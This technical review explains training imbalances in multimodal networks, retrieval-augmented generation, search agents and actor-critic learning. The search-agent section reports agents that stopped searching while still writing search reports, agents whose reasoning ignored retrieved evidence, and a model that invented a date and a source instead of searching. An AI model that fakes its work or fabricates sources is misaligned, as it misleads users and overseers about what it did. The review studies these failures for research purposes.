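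The example has no noise and its two inputs are interchangeable, so it can't show whether relying on one of them harms accuracy on new data. If the weak input held information that the strong one lacked, some error would remain after the strong pathway had finished learning. The weak pathway could learn from that error, so it would be delayed rather than permanently excluded. In networks with more parameters than the training data require, however, a long delay can become permanent, because the network may fit the remaining training error by overfitting to the input it already uses. The example also doesn't explain how one of two equally good inputs comes to dominate, because two pathways of equal strength would keep whatever ratio they started with.

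### Networks that combine sound, images and text

A network that receives several kinds of input, called modalities, can do worse than one that receives a single modality, even though it could learn to ignore the extra ones. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, measured the gap on Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips of 400 kinds of human action. A network that received only the images classified 72.6% of the test clips correctly. Adding sound lowered the figure to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow, a record of movement between frames, lowered it to 70.0%.

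The combined networks usually fitted the training clips better than the image-only network but did worse on new ones, so Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting. Sound began to overfit sooner than images, so no single training schedule suited both. This explanation differs slightly from the shared-error argument, which concerns a part that learns too little. Their results show that joint training can worsen performance on new clips, but not that one modality deprived another of its training signal.

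Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured reliance on each modality more directly. Their networks had one branch per modality, with connecting layers that passed information between the branches. Each branch made its own prediction. They measured a branch's reliance on the other modality by replacing the information arriving from it with an average over the training data and recording the proportional drop in accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, replacing the depth information reduced the colour branch's accuracy by 63%, while replacing the colour information reduced the depth branch's accuracy by 1%.

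Each branch also had its own term in the loss, but the colour branch could still reduce its loss by using information from the depth branch instead of learning from its own input. Wu and colleagues' greedy learner hypothesis is that such networks come to rely on whichever modality they learn from fastest.

In one test, both branches received identical inputs. Many of the trained networks still relied mainly on one branch, although neither branch dominated more often than the other. Since the inputs were identical, this imbalance must have arisen during training. The evidence that learning speed is the cause is less direct. Estimates of speed based on gradient sizes followed the same pattern as reliance, but a part that the network already relies on may also receive larger gradients.

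Their experiment with handwritten digits is more convincing because it changed the learning speeds. Each example had a grey image and a coloured one. The colour usually matched the digit in the training data but seldom did in the test data. A network trained on the grey images alone scored 99%. A network trained jointly on both scored 45%, and speeding up its slower branch during training raised the score to 91%. They designed the data so that the easy cue would mislead, so the experiment shows how much harm greedy learning can do but not how often it does so.

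### How a small lead becomes a large one

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that one modality can win even when the initial difference is small. In their model, each encoder starts with random weights that happen to match the useful features slightly. The match, Γ, grows at a rate proportional to

Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3

This is faster than the compound growth in the two-pathway example. With q = 3, if one encoder starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010, the second has only reached about 0.1 by the time the first reaches 1. The ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to about 10.

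The proof shows that, for each class of object, one modality's encoder very probably learns the relevant feature while the other's stays close to its random start. The network still classifies all its training examples correctly. Which encoder learns the feature can differ from class to class, and even a much weaker modality's encoder has some chance of being the one that does. The combined network's error on new data is therefore roughly a weighted average of the single-modality networks' errors. For example, if those errors are 1% and 5% and the better modality's encoder learns the feature for 80% of the classes, the combined error is about 1.8%, which is worse than the 1% from the better modality alone.

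Huang and colleagues assume a very large number of classes, single-layer encoders, and features that do not overlap. The runaway growth also depends on their activation function, the curve that determines how a unit responds to its input, which they chose as a smooth substitute for a common one. They prove that the losing encoder, used alone, has an error of at least 1/K for K classes, but they overstate this result by describing it as almost random guessing. With 100 classes, the bound is 1%, whereas random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time.

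Their experiment gives some support to the idea that the encoders compete separately on each class. They trained a network to classify items from images and text, then froze each encoder and tested it separately. The image encoder scored zero on classes such as "fabric" and "business", although a network trained only on images had some success on them.

*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the imbalance in bits on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which actors express six emotions. The method divides the information about the emotion into four portions: what only the sound provides, what only the picture provides, what both provide, and what appears only when the two are considered together. In ordinary joint training, sound had about 2.0 bits of unique information and the picture had almost none. The portion that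 required both was negligible. The visual branch stayed below 48% accuracy, but reached 53.4% when trained alone.

Identifying one of six equally common emotions takes only 2.58 bits, so 2.0 bits looks high for a sound branch that was at best about 65% accurate. The difference between the modalities is probably more reliable than the figure itself. The figures measure what the encoders had learned rather than what the recordings contained. The visual network's score when trained alone shows that the faces held useful information that joint training failed to extract.

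Other work also indicates that early training matters most. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found early periods with lasting effects on how networks combined sources, even when the sources were stereo pictures and multiple views of the same scene, so that none was more informative than another. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes three models that look for anomalies in colour images and depth data. Blurring the images early in training reduced accuracy, and longer training did not repair the loss, as one would expect if early leads compound.

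*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) instead attributes the loss of a modality to units in the combining layers that respond to features from several modalities at once, together with neural networks' tendency toward simple solutions. This could happen alongside competition between encoders, but it would mean that equalising their learning speeds might not be enough. The paper suggests training the failing modality's encoder to imitate the successful one.

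### Slowing the leader, hiding it, or giving others a head start

Gradient rebalancing changes how fast each part learns. In the two-pathway example, halving the strong pathway's learning rate makes both products grow equally, and the final split changes from 98/2 to 67/33. The OGM-GE method does something similar in real networks by tracking each modality's contribution during training, scaling down the dominant modality's gradients and adding noise. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* argues that scaling down the whole gradient also suppresses useful learning. It proposes intervening only once the dominant modality has stopped gaining useful information, and only in directions that don't help the task.

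Wang and colleagues' method, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier and loss, in addition to the loss for the combined network. The weight of each loss is proportional to G/O², where G is the improvement on held-out data and O is the growth in the gap between training and held-out performance. A modality that overfits twice as fast for the same improvement therefore gets a quarter of the weight. On Kinetics, this raised the accuracy of the network with sound and images to 74.7%, or 75.8% when the researchers updated the loss weights during training, compared with 72.6% for images alone.

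*MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in a survey of remedies, describes modality dropout, which randomly withholds a whole modality during training. When the strong input is missing, the error returns and the weak part can learn from it. Suppose training in the two-pathway example hides each pathway a quarter of the time, and never both at once. The loss is then lowest when each pathway supplies 0.6 of the target, whatever their strengths. This removes the imbalance, but the output is now 20% too high when both pathways are present and 40% too low when one is missing. A real network can adapt in more ways, but it must still use the same parameters whichever inputs are present. On the coloured digits, Wu and colleagues' random method, modelled on modality dropout, scored 74%, while their method guided by learning speed scored 91%.

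With separate pretraining, each encoder learns from its own input before the system combines them. Tang and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining strongly affects accuracy. On CREMA-D, they pretrained the sound encoder for 5 passes through the data and varied the visual encoder's pretraining. Final accuracy was 60.1% with one pass for the visual encoder and 81.3% with 100. But too much pretraining of the sound encoder reduced accuracy, from 83.0% with 5 passes to 76.9% with 25, when the visual encoder had 200.

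This may help explain why earlier attempts gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues reported no benefit from pretraining on Kinetics. Tang and colleagues' theory predicts failure if the weaker encoder gets too little preparation, if the stronger one gets more, or if the weaker one gets so much that it becomes dominant. To find a suitable point, their method pauses whichever encoder is ahead and starts joint training soon after the estimated joint information peaks.

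### Is balance the right goal?

In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) compared several rebalancing methods with a plain network that joined the features from each modality and trained on them together. They used two collections of videos in which people express opinions. On the smaller collection, CMU-MOSI, the plain network scored 54.9% with sound and video, while the rebalanced networks scored between 47.3% and 53.7%. With text and video, the plain network scored 74.4% and the rebalanced networks scored between 73.5% and 75.5%. On the larger collection, CMU-MOSEI, no method changed the accuracy by more than 0.8 points. Separate pretraining did better than all the rebalancing methods when text was one of the inputs, but worse than the plain network with sound and video on CMU-MOSI.

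ReconBoost, which updates the modalities in turn, lost 7.6 points on the sound and video of CMU-MOSI in Kaffeza and colleagues' experiments, but gained 20 points over plain joint training on CREMA-D in Tang and colleagues' comparison. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues trained their encoders from scratch. Kaffeza and colleagues used fixed features that other systems had extracted, so much of the learning that competition could have disrupted had taken place before their joint training began.

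Kaffeza and colleagues think the main problem is that these methods confuse how quickly a modality reduces the training loss with how much it contributes to correct predictions. The two-pathway example supports this criticism, because splits of 98 to 2 and 67 to 33 both give a loss of zero, so the loss can't show which is better. Slowing the faster input helped with the coloured digits because that input was misleading. In sentiment analysis, text is both the quickest modality to learn from and the most informative, so there is much less to gain from slowing it. Kaffeza and colleagues recommend measuring each modality's contribution on held-out data. Their first step towards this gave more stable estimates but didn't consistently improve accuracy.

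Balance may still be worthwhile when the aim is to have a backup. In *SiMO*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted vehicles to detect objects even if one sensor failed. They argue that competition is largely inevitable when models for cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) are trained together from start to finish, because lidar gives three-dimensional positions directly while a camera system has to infer them. They base this hypothesis partly on how much faster lidar models learn. To avoid the competition, they train each sensor's encoder separately and freeze it before training the layers that combine the two.

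Even well-balanced encoders may fail to find information that exists only in the combination of their inputs. Recognising sarcasm, for example, may require both a speaker's expression and tone of voice. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, examine a balancing method that shuffles one modality's features among examples and rewards its encoder when the prediction changes. This encourages the model to use each modality, but not to combine them. They add a penalty that applies unless the combined prediction beats the average of the single-modality predictions by a set margin, and report better results on five datasets. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* argues that encoders pretrained separately also fail to capture such joint information, and recommends training across modalities from the start. Developers may therefore have to choose between protecting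 a slow encoder from early competition and letting it learn alongside the other inputs.

### Experts that receive no training

Competition can be even more severe in mixture-of-experts models. Chowdhury and colleagues describe these as models in which a learned router sends each token, such as a word or part of a word, to a small set of subnetworks called experts. An expert that isn't chosen produces no output for that token, so it normally learns nothing from it. If the router slightly favours one expert at the start, that expert gets more training and improves, which makes the router more likely to choose it again. In routing collapse, this continues until a few experts handle nearly everything and the rest remain almost untrained. A common remedy is to add a load-balancing term to the loss, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and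 Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, the term is 4 if the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, and 1 if it uses them all equally. Other designs limit how many tokens an expert can accept or raise the router's scores for underused experts. Pushing too hard for equal use can send tokens to unsuitable experts. Equal use also doesn't guarantee that the experts do different work, since four experts could each process a quarter of the tokens and still compute nearly the same function.

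## Why do models ignore the documents they retrieve?

A language model can often answer a question without looking anything up, because its parameters already store many facts from its training text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a retriever, which searches a collection such as Wikipedia and passes a few documents to the language model, called the generator. The stored facts can let the generator learn to answer from the question alone, in which case the documents have no effect on its answers and the retriever gets no training signal. A separate problem is that the generator may rely on its stored facts even when the retriever finds the right document.

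### The document as a hidden variable

Training data usually pair a question x with an answer y but don't record which document d supports the answer. Developers can train the two parts separately, but *CLaRa* (2025) warns that the retriever's idea of relevance then often differs from what the generator needs. Joint training treats the document as a hidden variable and sums over the possibilities:

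p(y|x) = Σ p(d|x) · p(y|x, d)

Here p(d|x) is the probability the retriever gives to a document, and p(y|x, d) is the probability the generator gives to the right answer after reading it. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, built a retriever that gives every document a relevance score and converts the scores into probabilities. Since a sum over millions of documents would be too slow, they included only the few with the highest scores. They also worked out how strongly one training step pushes each document's score up or down:

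r(d) = p(d|x) · [p(y|x, d) / p(y|x) − 1]

The push is positive only if the document makes the right answer more likely than the retrieved documents do on average. Suppose the retriever gives document A a probability of 0.6 and document B 0.4:

| Chance of right answer with A | With B | Overall | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
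| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.892 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

The retriever learns nothing in the second and third rows, although the generator is poor in one and excellent in the other. In the last row, A is still the better document, but the training signal favoring it is about fifty times weaker than in the top row. A generator that has memorized the answer leaves the retriever little to learn from, as with the shared error in multimodal networks.

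A system that passes the top-ranked documents to the generator without weighting them by p(d|x) also blocks the gradient to the retriever, because selection is all-or-nothing. *CLaRa* keeps the hard selection but computes the gradient as if the choice had been gradual. This lets the gradient reach the retriever, but it is still zero if the generator responds identically to every document.

### Cold starts and retrieval collapse

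REALM learned by filling in blanks in sentences with the help of retrieved documents. Guu and colleagues describe a vicious cycle that can begin at the start of training. An untrained retriever returns documents that have little to do with the sentence, so the generator learns to ignore them. The retriever then receives no useful gradient and cannot improve. They trained the retriever beforehand to avoid this cycle, but their ablations do not include a run without that step, so they did not measure the cycle itself.

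The REALM experiments show the importance of training on a task that needs documents. A model can often fill in a missing "of" from grammar, but a missing name or date is more likely to require a fact. When training blanked out names and dates, REALM later answered 38.2% of development questions correctly. Before any training on questions, its retriever's top five documents included the answer 38.5% of the time. With randomly chosen blanks, these figures fell to 32.3% and 24.2%.

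In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) reported a complete collapse in preliminary experiments on tasks such as story generation. The retriever learned to return the same documents whatever the input, and the generator learned to ignore them, so the system performed no better than BART, the language model it was built on. They suggest this may happen because stories have less explicit need for facts, or because long outputs give the retriever less informative gradients. They gave no figures for these runs and did not test either explanation.

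The same design worked well on factual questions. Lewis and colleagues asked it who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's copy, those figures fell to 12% and 4%, so its answers clearly depended on the documents.

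### Warm starts and retrievers that receive the answer

A warm start means training the retriever before joint training, so that some of the documents it first retrieves are useful. Guu and colleagues used the inverse cloze task, in which the retriever receives a sentence and has to find the document it came from. Lewis and colleagues began with a retriever that had already learned to find documents containing the answers to known questions. In *RetGen*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a similar system to continue conversations and scientific abstracts, and they also say that the retriever needs a good starting point. But a warm start supplies only an initial signal, which can still fade if the generator can do the task just as well without documents.

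Open-ended tasks create another difficulty. A remark about a city could lead to a good reply about its food or its history, but the training data contain only one reply. The retriever may return a relevant document that has nothing to do with that reply, which teaches the generator that documents are of little help. Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight*, added a guide retriever, q(d|x, y), which receives the recorded reply as well as the conversation. Training maximizes

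E[log p(y|x, d)] − KL(q(d|x, y) ‖ p(d|x))

where E is an average over documents chosen by the guide. This is the evidence lower bound from variational autoencoders, with a document in place of the latent code. The first term trains the generator on documents that match the reply. The KL term trains the ordinary retriever to find those documents without the reply.

Paranjape and colleagues tested the method on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia. With it, the ordinary retriever placed the right passage in its top ten 63.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% when training used the sum over documents. The generator's replies also had 19% more overlap with the top passage, counting only rare words not already in the conversation. On web questions from MS MARCO, where the range of acceptable answers is narrower, the retriever improved only from 53.2%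 to 54.4%. The smaller gain supports their explanation.

The guide takes the reply as input, so it can't be used after training, when the reply hasn't been written yet. Paranjape and colleagues therefore gradually mixed in documents from the ordinary retriever during training, so that the generator would learn to use them. They also noticed that the retriever and generator learn at different rates, and that the two terms of their objective make it possible to train each for as long as necessary.

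According to Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, guide retrievers of this kind learn from biased or very noisy gradients. Their alternative uses the guide to propose documents and then filters the proposals:

1. The guide proposes a document.
2. The system computes its weight, w(d) = p(d|x) · p(y|x, d) / q(d|x, y).
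3. The proposal replaces the current document with probability min(1, w(new) / w(current)). If the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, for example, the probability is 40%.
4. After several rounds, the retriever, guide and generator all train on the resulting documents as if a person had labelled them correct.

Their results on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, show why it is worth measuring the two parts separately:

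| Training method | Right document ranked first | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over documents | 36.01% | 72.82% |
| Guide retriever | 36.81% | 72.26% |
| Joint stochastic approximation | 37.39% | 75.23% |

Compared with the sum over documents, the guide retriever improved retrieval but made the answers slightly worse. This is weak evidence because both differences are under one point and GPT-4o chose which documents counted as right. Cao and colleagues report the same pattern on MS MARCO, but one measure of answer quality fell by only 0.09 points there, and another rose by 0.16.

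A further experiment suggests that the generator had not learned to use the better documents. Cao and colleagues froze the retrievers and trained the generators further, with ten documents at a time. On TriviaQA, the system trained with a guide then scored 75.54%, compared with 74.84% for the system trained with the sum.

Joint stochastic approximation does not solve the problem in the two-document example. If p(y|x, d) is the same for every document, it cancels out of the ratio in step 3. The filtered documents are then a sample from the retriever's distribution, and training on them leaves the retriever unchanged on average. Cao and colleagues started from pretrained retrievers, so their experiments do not show how well the method works when the retriever starts untrained.

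### When a document contradicts memory

Even with a perfect retriever, a generator may ignore a document that contradicts a fact it has memorized. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes earlier experiments with very different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct answer in existing passages with a wrong one, and models kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the passages, since a passage with only the answer changed still contains details that fit the original answer.

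His own experiment used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. He grouped them by how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia page, and paired each with a false document consisting of one confident sentence. Some trials simply put the document before the question. In others, the model first gave its own answer and then received the document. A separate test on 100 of the questions told the model which source to use. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model adopted the false answer:

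| Model | Document alone, well-known facts | After answering, little-known facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

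When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. So in this experiment, models given only one document seldom ignored it, even when it was wrong. They resisted more when they had already committed to an answer and when the fact was well known. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the instruction had a far larger effect than either of these factors. Changing the instruction can therefore take the same document from determining the answer to having almost no effect on it.

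The results probably overstate how easily a document displaces correct knowledge. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many trials they had no correct memory to override. When Llama was told in a single message what it had answered before, it adopted the false answer for 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but for 57% of those it had got right. The one-sentence documents were also much simpler than the long, partly relevant pages that a real retriever returns.

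Some attention heads, small units that move information between words, seem to favour either the document or the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably control which source the model follows.

### Search agents that stop searching

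A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides when to answer. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This can lead the agent to stop searching altogether. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single language model to play every role in a team. A leader divides up a question, searchers look up information and write reports, and an answerer replies using the reports and its own knowledge.

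In one version, the searchers' reward depended only on the final answer. The share of runs on development questions that involved no search rose from 0.5% after 300 training steps to 100% after 400. In 20,000 test runs, the team never searched, but it still produced subtasks and search reports in 99.5% of them. It answered 17.8% of questions correctly, down from 28.6% before training.

Sun and colleagues point out that a final-answer reward gives every searcher in a run the same credit, even if the leader discards its report. It also gives the searchers no signal when all the attempts at a question succeed or all fail. The collapse may also have happened partly because skipping the search made it easier to finish a run. By their figures, only 49.9% of runs produced a final answer at step 300, compared with 99.3% at step 400, when there was no searching. However, accuracy among the finished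 runs fell from about 52% to 22%. A small bonus to the leader for search activity did not prevent the collapse.

The remedy was a teacher model that had first learned to search in a simpler team with one searcher and one answerer. During training of the full team, the teacher rated each word or word fragment the searchers wrote, and the score rose to 38.7%. The score was 29.5% with an untrained model as teacher and 29.8% with no direct training of the searchers. Training the searchers on the final-answer reward was therefore worse than not training them directly, at least in this experiment, which did not repeat the training runs to measure how much the results vary.

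An agent can also keep searching but disregard the results. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence fabrication" for reasoning that is not based on the information an agent retrieved. The paper reports rates of 16.0% for Search-R1, 13.4% for IKEA and 11.1% for AutoRefine, three agents trained by reinforcement learning. It blames a reward that is the same whether a correct answer came from the documents or from memory. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) makes the same criticism of Search-R1.

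Huang and colleagues' method separates retrieved documents from the model's memory. For each query, the system retrieves documents and prompts the model to recall relevant information without the earlier reasoning in its context. The agent receives both results with labels and must declare which one it used. It gets an extra reward if its answer matches the declared source. The method reduced evidence fabrication to about 4% and raised average accuracy with a small model to 41.4%, compared with 38.6% for the best alternative.

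There are two reasons for caution. Another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the supplied information, under instructions to ignore whether the answer was correct, so a correct answer from memory could count as fabrication. And the extra reward depends only on whether the answer agrees with the declared source, so when both sources contain the same answer, the agent gets the reward whichever source it names.

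The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes two cases in which a model failed to use retrieval or its own reasoning in its answer. In one, a visual search succeeded and the model reasoned to the correct judgement, but its final answer contradicted that judgement. In the other, the model acknowledged that it was unsure of a date, decided not to use its search tool, and invented both a date and a source.

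### When ignoring a document is right

A generator should ignore documents that are irrelevant or wrong, and it doesn't need a document for a fact it can already state reliably. Guu and colleagues included an empty document among the candidates, so that the retriever could favour it when no other document was needed. Lewis and colleagues found that their system learned to do something similar without an empty document, always returning one particular set of documents for web questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval. This constant output probably did little harm.

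A model's need for a document can change from word to word. Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. A document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun" but not the rest of the title. BART could complete the title from "The Sun" on its own, so the document helped select the book and BART supplied the remaining words from memory.

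Some developers deliberately train agents to search less. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes how IKEA's reward favours correct answers that needed fewer searches. *SAAS* (2026) describes a way to decide which questions need a search. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. If it does well enough without searching, training discourages searches for that question. The comparison has to continue throughout training because the agent may learn to answer questions it once had to look up.

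Agents can also rely on their tools too much. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop querying a source after judging its results useless. It also cites work in which agents used wrong tool output in their answers even when they had noted the conflict in their reasoning. Training an agent to use every document would make this worse.

A model's memory is a poor substitute for retrieved documents when a fact is obscure or may have changed since training, as with the world leaders, or when a user has asked what a particular document says. Even a correct answer from memory is a problem if the system presents a document as its source, because a reader who checks the document isn't checking what produced the answer.

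## Can a critic dominate the actor it trains?

In actor-critic learning, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, helps train it. The actor receives the current state s of a task, such as the positions of a robot's joints, and produces an action a. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the actor keeps behaving as it does now. This estimate, called a value, is written V(s) if it depends only on the state and Q(s, a) if it also depends on the action. The critic learns by comparing its estimates with the actual rewards and, in most methods, with its own later estimates. Once training ends, only the actor has to run, so the critic can affect the finished system only through what the actor learned from it.

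### Weights and slopes

In one family of methods, the critic's estimate acts as a weight. The actor gives each action a probability π(a|s), tries one, and receives a total reward R. With θ for the actor's parameters, the update is proportional to

(R − V(s)) · ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θ

Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training language models, works this way.

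In the other family, the actor outputs one continuous action, such as a force, and training moves it in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. The update is proportional to

∂Q/∂a · ∂a/∂θ

Here the actor learns only from the critic's slope. If the critic gives every nearby action the same value, the slope is zero and the actor stops learning.

A flat critic does much less harm when it acts as a weight. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof. Averaged over the actor's choices, the term containing V(s) equals V(s) times the slope of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its slope is zero. An estimate that doesn't depend on the action therefore leaves the average update unchanged, however wrong it is.

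Individual updates can still go badly wrong. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) examines a single critic that serves several versions of a task. Suppose a good action earns 10 and a bad one 9 in an easy level of a game, but 1 and 0 in a hard level. If the actor chooses each action half the time, a critic that can't tell the levels apart will estimate 5 for both. In the hard level, the actor's score for the good action then changes as follows:

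| Critic's estimate | After trying the good action | After trying the bad action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 (always) | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 5 (shared) | −2.00 | +2.50 | +0.25 |

With the shared critic, trying the good action makes it less likely. The average update is still correct, but a real training run uses a limited number of samples and may go very differently. The paper fixes this by including the level in the critic's input. The proof no longer holds if the method replaces part of R with the critic's estimate for the next state, as many methods do to reduce noise. The next state depends on the action, so errors in that estimate can bias even the average update.

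### An accurate critic with no slope

A critic's value estimates can be flat because they are accurate. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) examines a method that trains the actor using the critic's slope, on a task that seems easy. The agent moves along a line and earns the reward for any step to the left of the start, however small. With the usual exploration noise, 6% of runs failed. With one action in ten replaced by a random one, about 1% still failed, although the training data regularly included rewarded steps. In every failed run, the actor had settled on moving right as far as possible.

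The deadlock develops in four steps:

1. Before the agent finds any reward, early updates push the actor to an extreme action, in these cases to the right.
2. The critic learns the value of the actor's current behaviour. At the start, every leftward step is worth the full reward and every rightward step is worth nothing, because the actor will keep moving right.
3. Around the actor's own action the critic is therefore flat, and the actor receives no update.
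4. Since the actor doesn't change, the critic's estimates stay correct and it doesn't change either.

When Matheron and colleagues replaced the agent's experience with that of a perfect policy after 20,000 training steps, the stuck runs stayed stuck. Finding the reward early mattered much more. Runs that found it in the first 50 steps always succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps.

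The deadlock arises when the critic learns faster than the actor. Some runs escaped because the critic learned slowly enough to leave a useful slope in the meantime. Speeding up the critic would make the problem worse, whereas extra training for the slower encoder prevented collapse in the autoencoders that He and colleagues studied. This explanation applies to tasks with rare rewards and deterministic environments. If the reward instead grew steadily as the agent moved left, an accurate critic would have a slope for the actor to follow.

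### Sharing a network with the critic

Dominance can also mean that the critic's loss controls a shared network, that the actor exploits the critic's errors, or that the actor is too small to use what the critic has learned. These problems have different remedies.

Many systems save computation by giving the actor and critic the same early layers, which train on the sum of the two losses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training. The relative size of the losses can be arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the critic's squared errors by 100 without changing which actions are best.

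Even perfectly balanced losses might not solve the problem. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) argues that the actor and critic need different information. In its example, an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor's choice depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the critic's estimate of future reward depends on how many parts remain. An actor given only the information the critic needs could not tell good parts from defective ones, and would do best to reject them all.

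Garcin and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many levels. They measured how the information in each network changed when a PPO agent had separate networks instead of a shared one:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
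| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

An actor with less information about the training level should do better on new levels, because it can't memorise a solution for each training level. The separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. This is good evidence for specialisation, but it doesn't show how much of the damage in shared networks comes from one loss dominating the other.

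The critic still influences the actor after the two are separated. The actor's network held 37% more information about future reward even though it no longer trained on the critic's loss. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor kept about the same fraction of the reward information in its observations, but the observations contained more of it. The critic had changed which actions the actor learned, which changed the data the agent collected. This bias generally reduced performance. However, two related algorithms deliberately train the actor's network to predict reward and benefit from doing so, apparently because they use large and varied batches of data.

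### Exploiting the critic's errors

An actor that follows the slope of the critic's estimates moves toward the action with the highest estimate, which may be high only because it is wrong. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages +0.5, so the action the actor chooses looks better on average than it is. The critic then uses such estimates to judge earlier states, which spreads the error. Here the critic's mistakes determine what the actor does, so its role is far from trivial.

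A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate, but this can overcorrect. With the same errors, the lower of two estimates for a single action averages −0.5, and this pessimism matters for small actors.

### How small can an actor be?

*Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (Mysore, El Mabsout et al., 2021) argues that the critic has a harder job than the actor because it must model how the world responds and how that leads to reward. In one of the paper's tasks, the best action equals the observed distance to a goal, so an actor with a single neuron can solve it. That actor failed to learn with a one-neuron critic but succeeded with a larger one.

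For harder tasks, they first found the smallest equal-sized actor and critic that reached a target score, then kept that critic and shrank the actor. They describe reductions of 70% to 97% in the actor's weights, averaging 77%, but their full results range from 98.6% down to zero, with no reduction in three of the 23 combinations of task and algorithm. Shrinking the actor could also lower the score, because the search accepted scores up to 10% below the target, and the target was sometimes already below the original score. On a simulated running task, the original networks for the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm scored 11,555, while the smallest accepted actor scored 9,619, or 17% less.

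Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, got a less favourable result. They kept SAC's critics at full size and cut the actor to 32%, 5% and 1% of its weights. Performance fell across a range of simulated movement tasks. The critics' value estimates also fell, and the critics overfitted, with larger errors on held-out data relative to their training errors.

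Much of the harm came from the data that small actors collected. Mastikhina and colleagues found that a full-size actor did worse when trained on a small actor's data, and that it did worse still as the collecting actor got smaller. The smallest actor generally improved when trained on a full-size actor's data, at least on the tasks where shrinking the actor had hurt most. Using the average or maximum of the two critics' estimates instead of the lower one also recovered much of the lost performance, and on some tasks the small actor then beat the original full-size system. Standard methods for reducing overfitting in the critic helped little.

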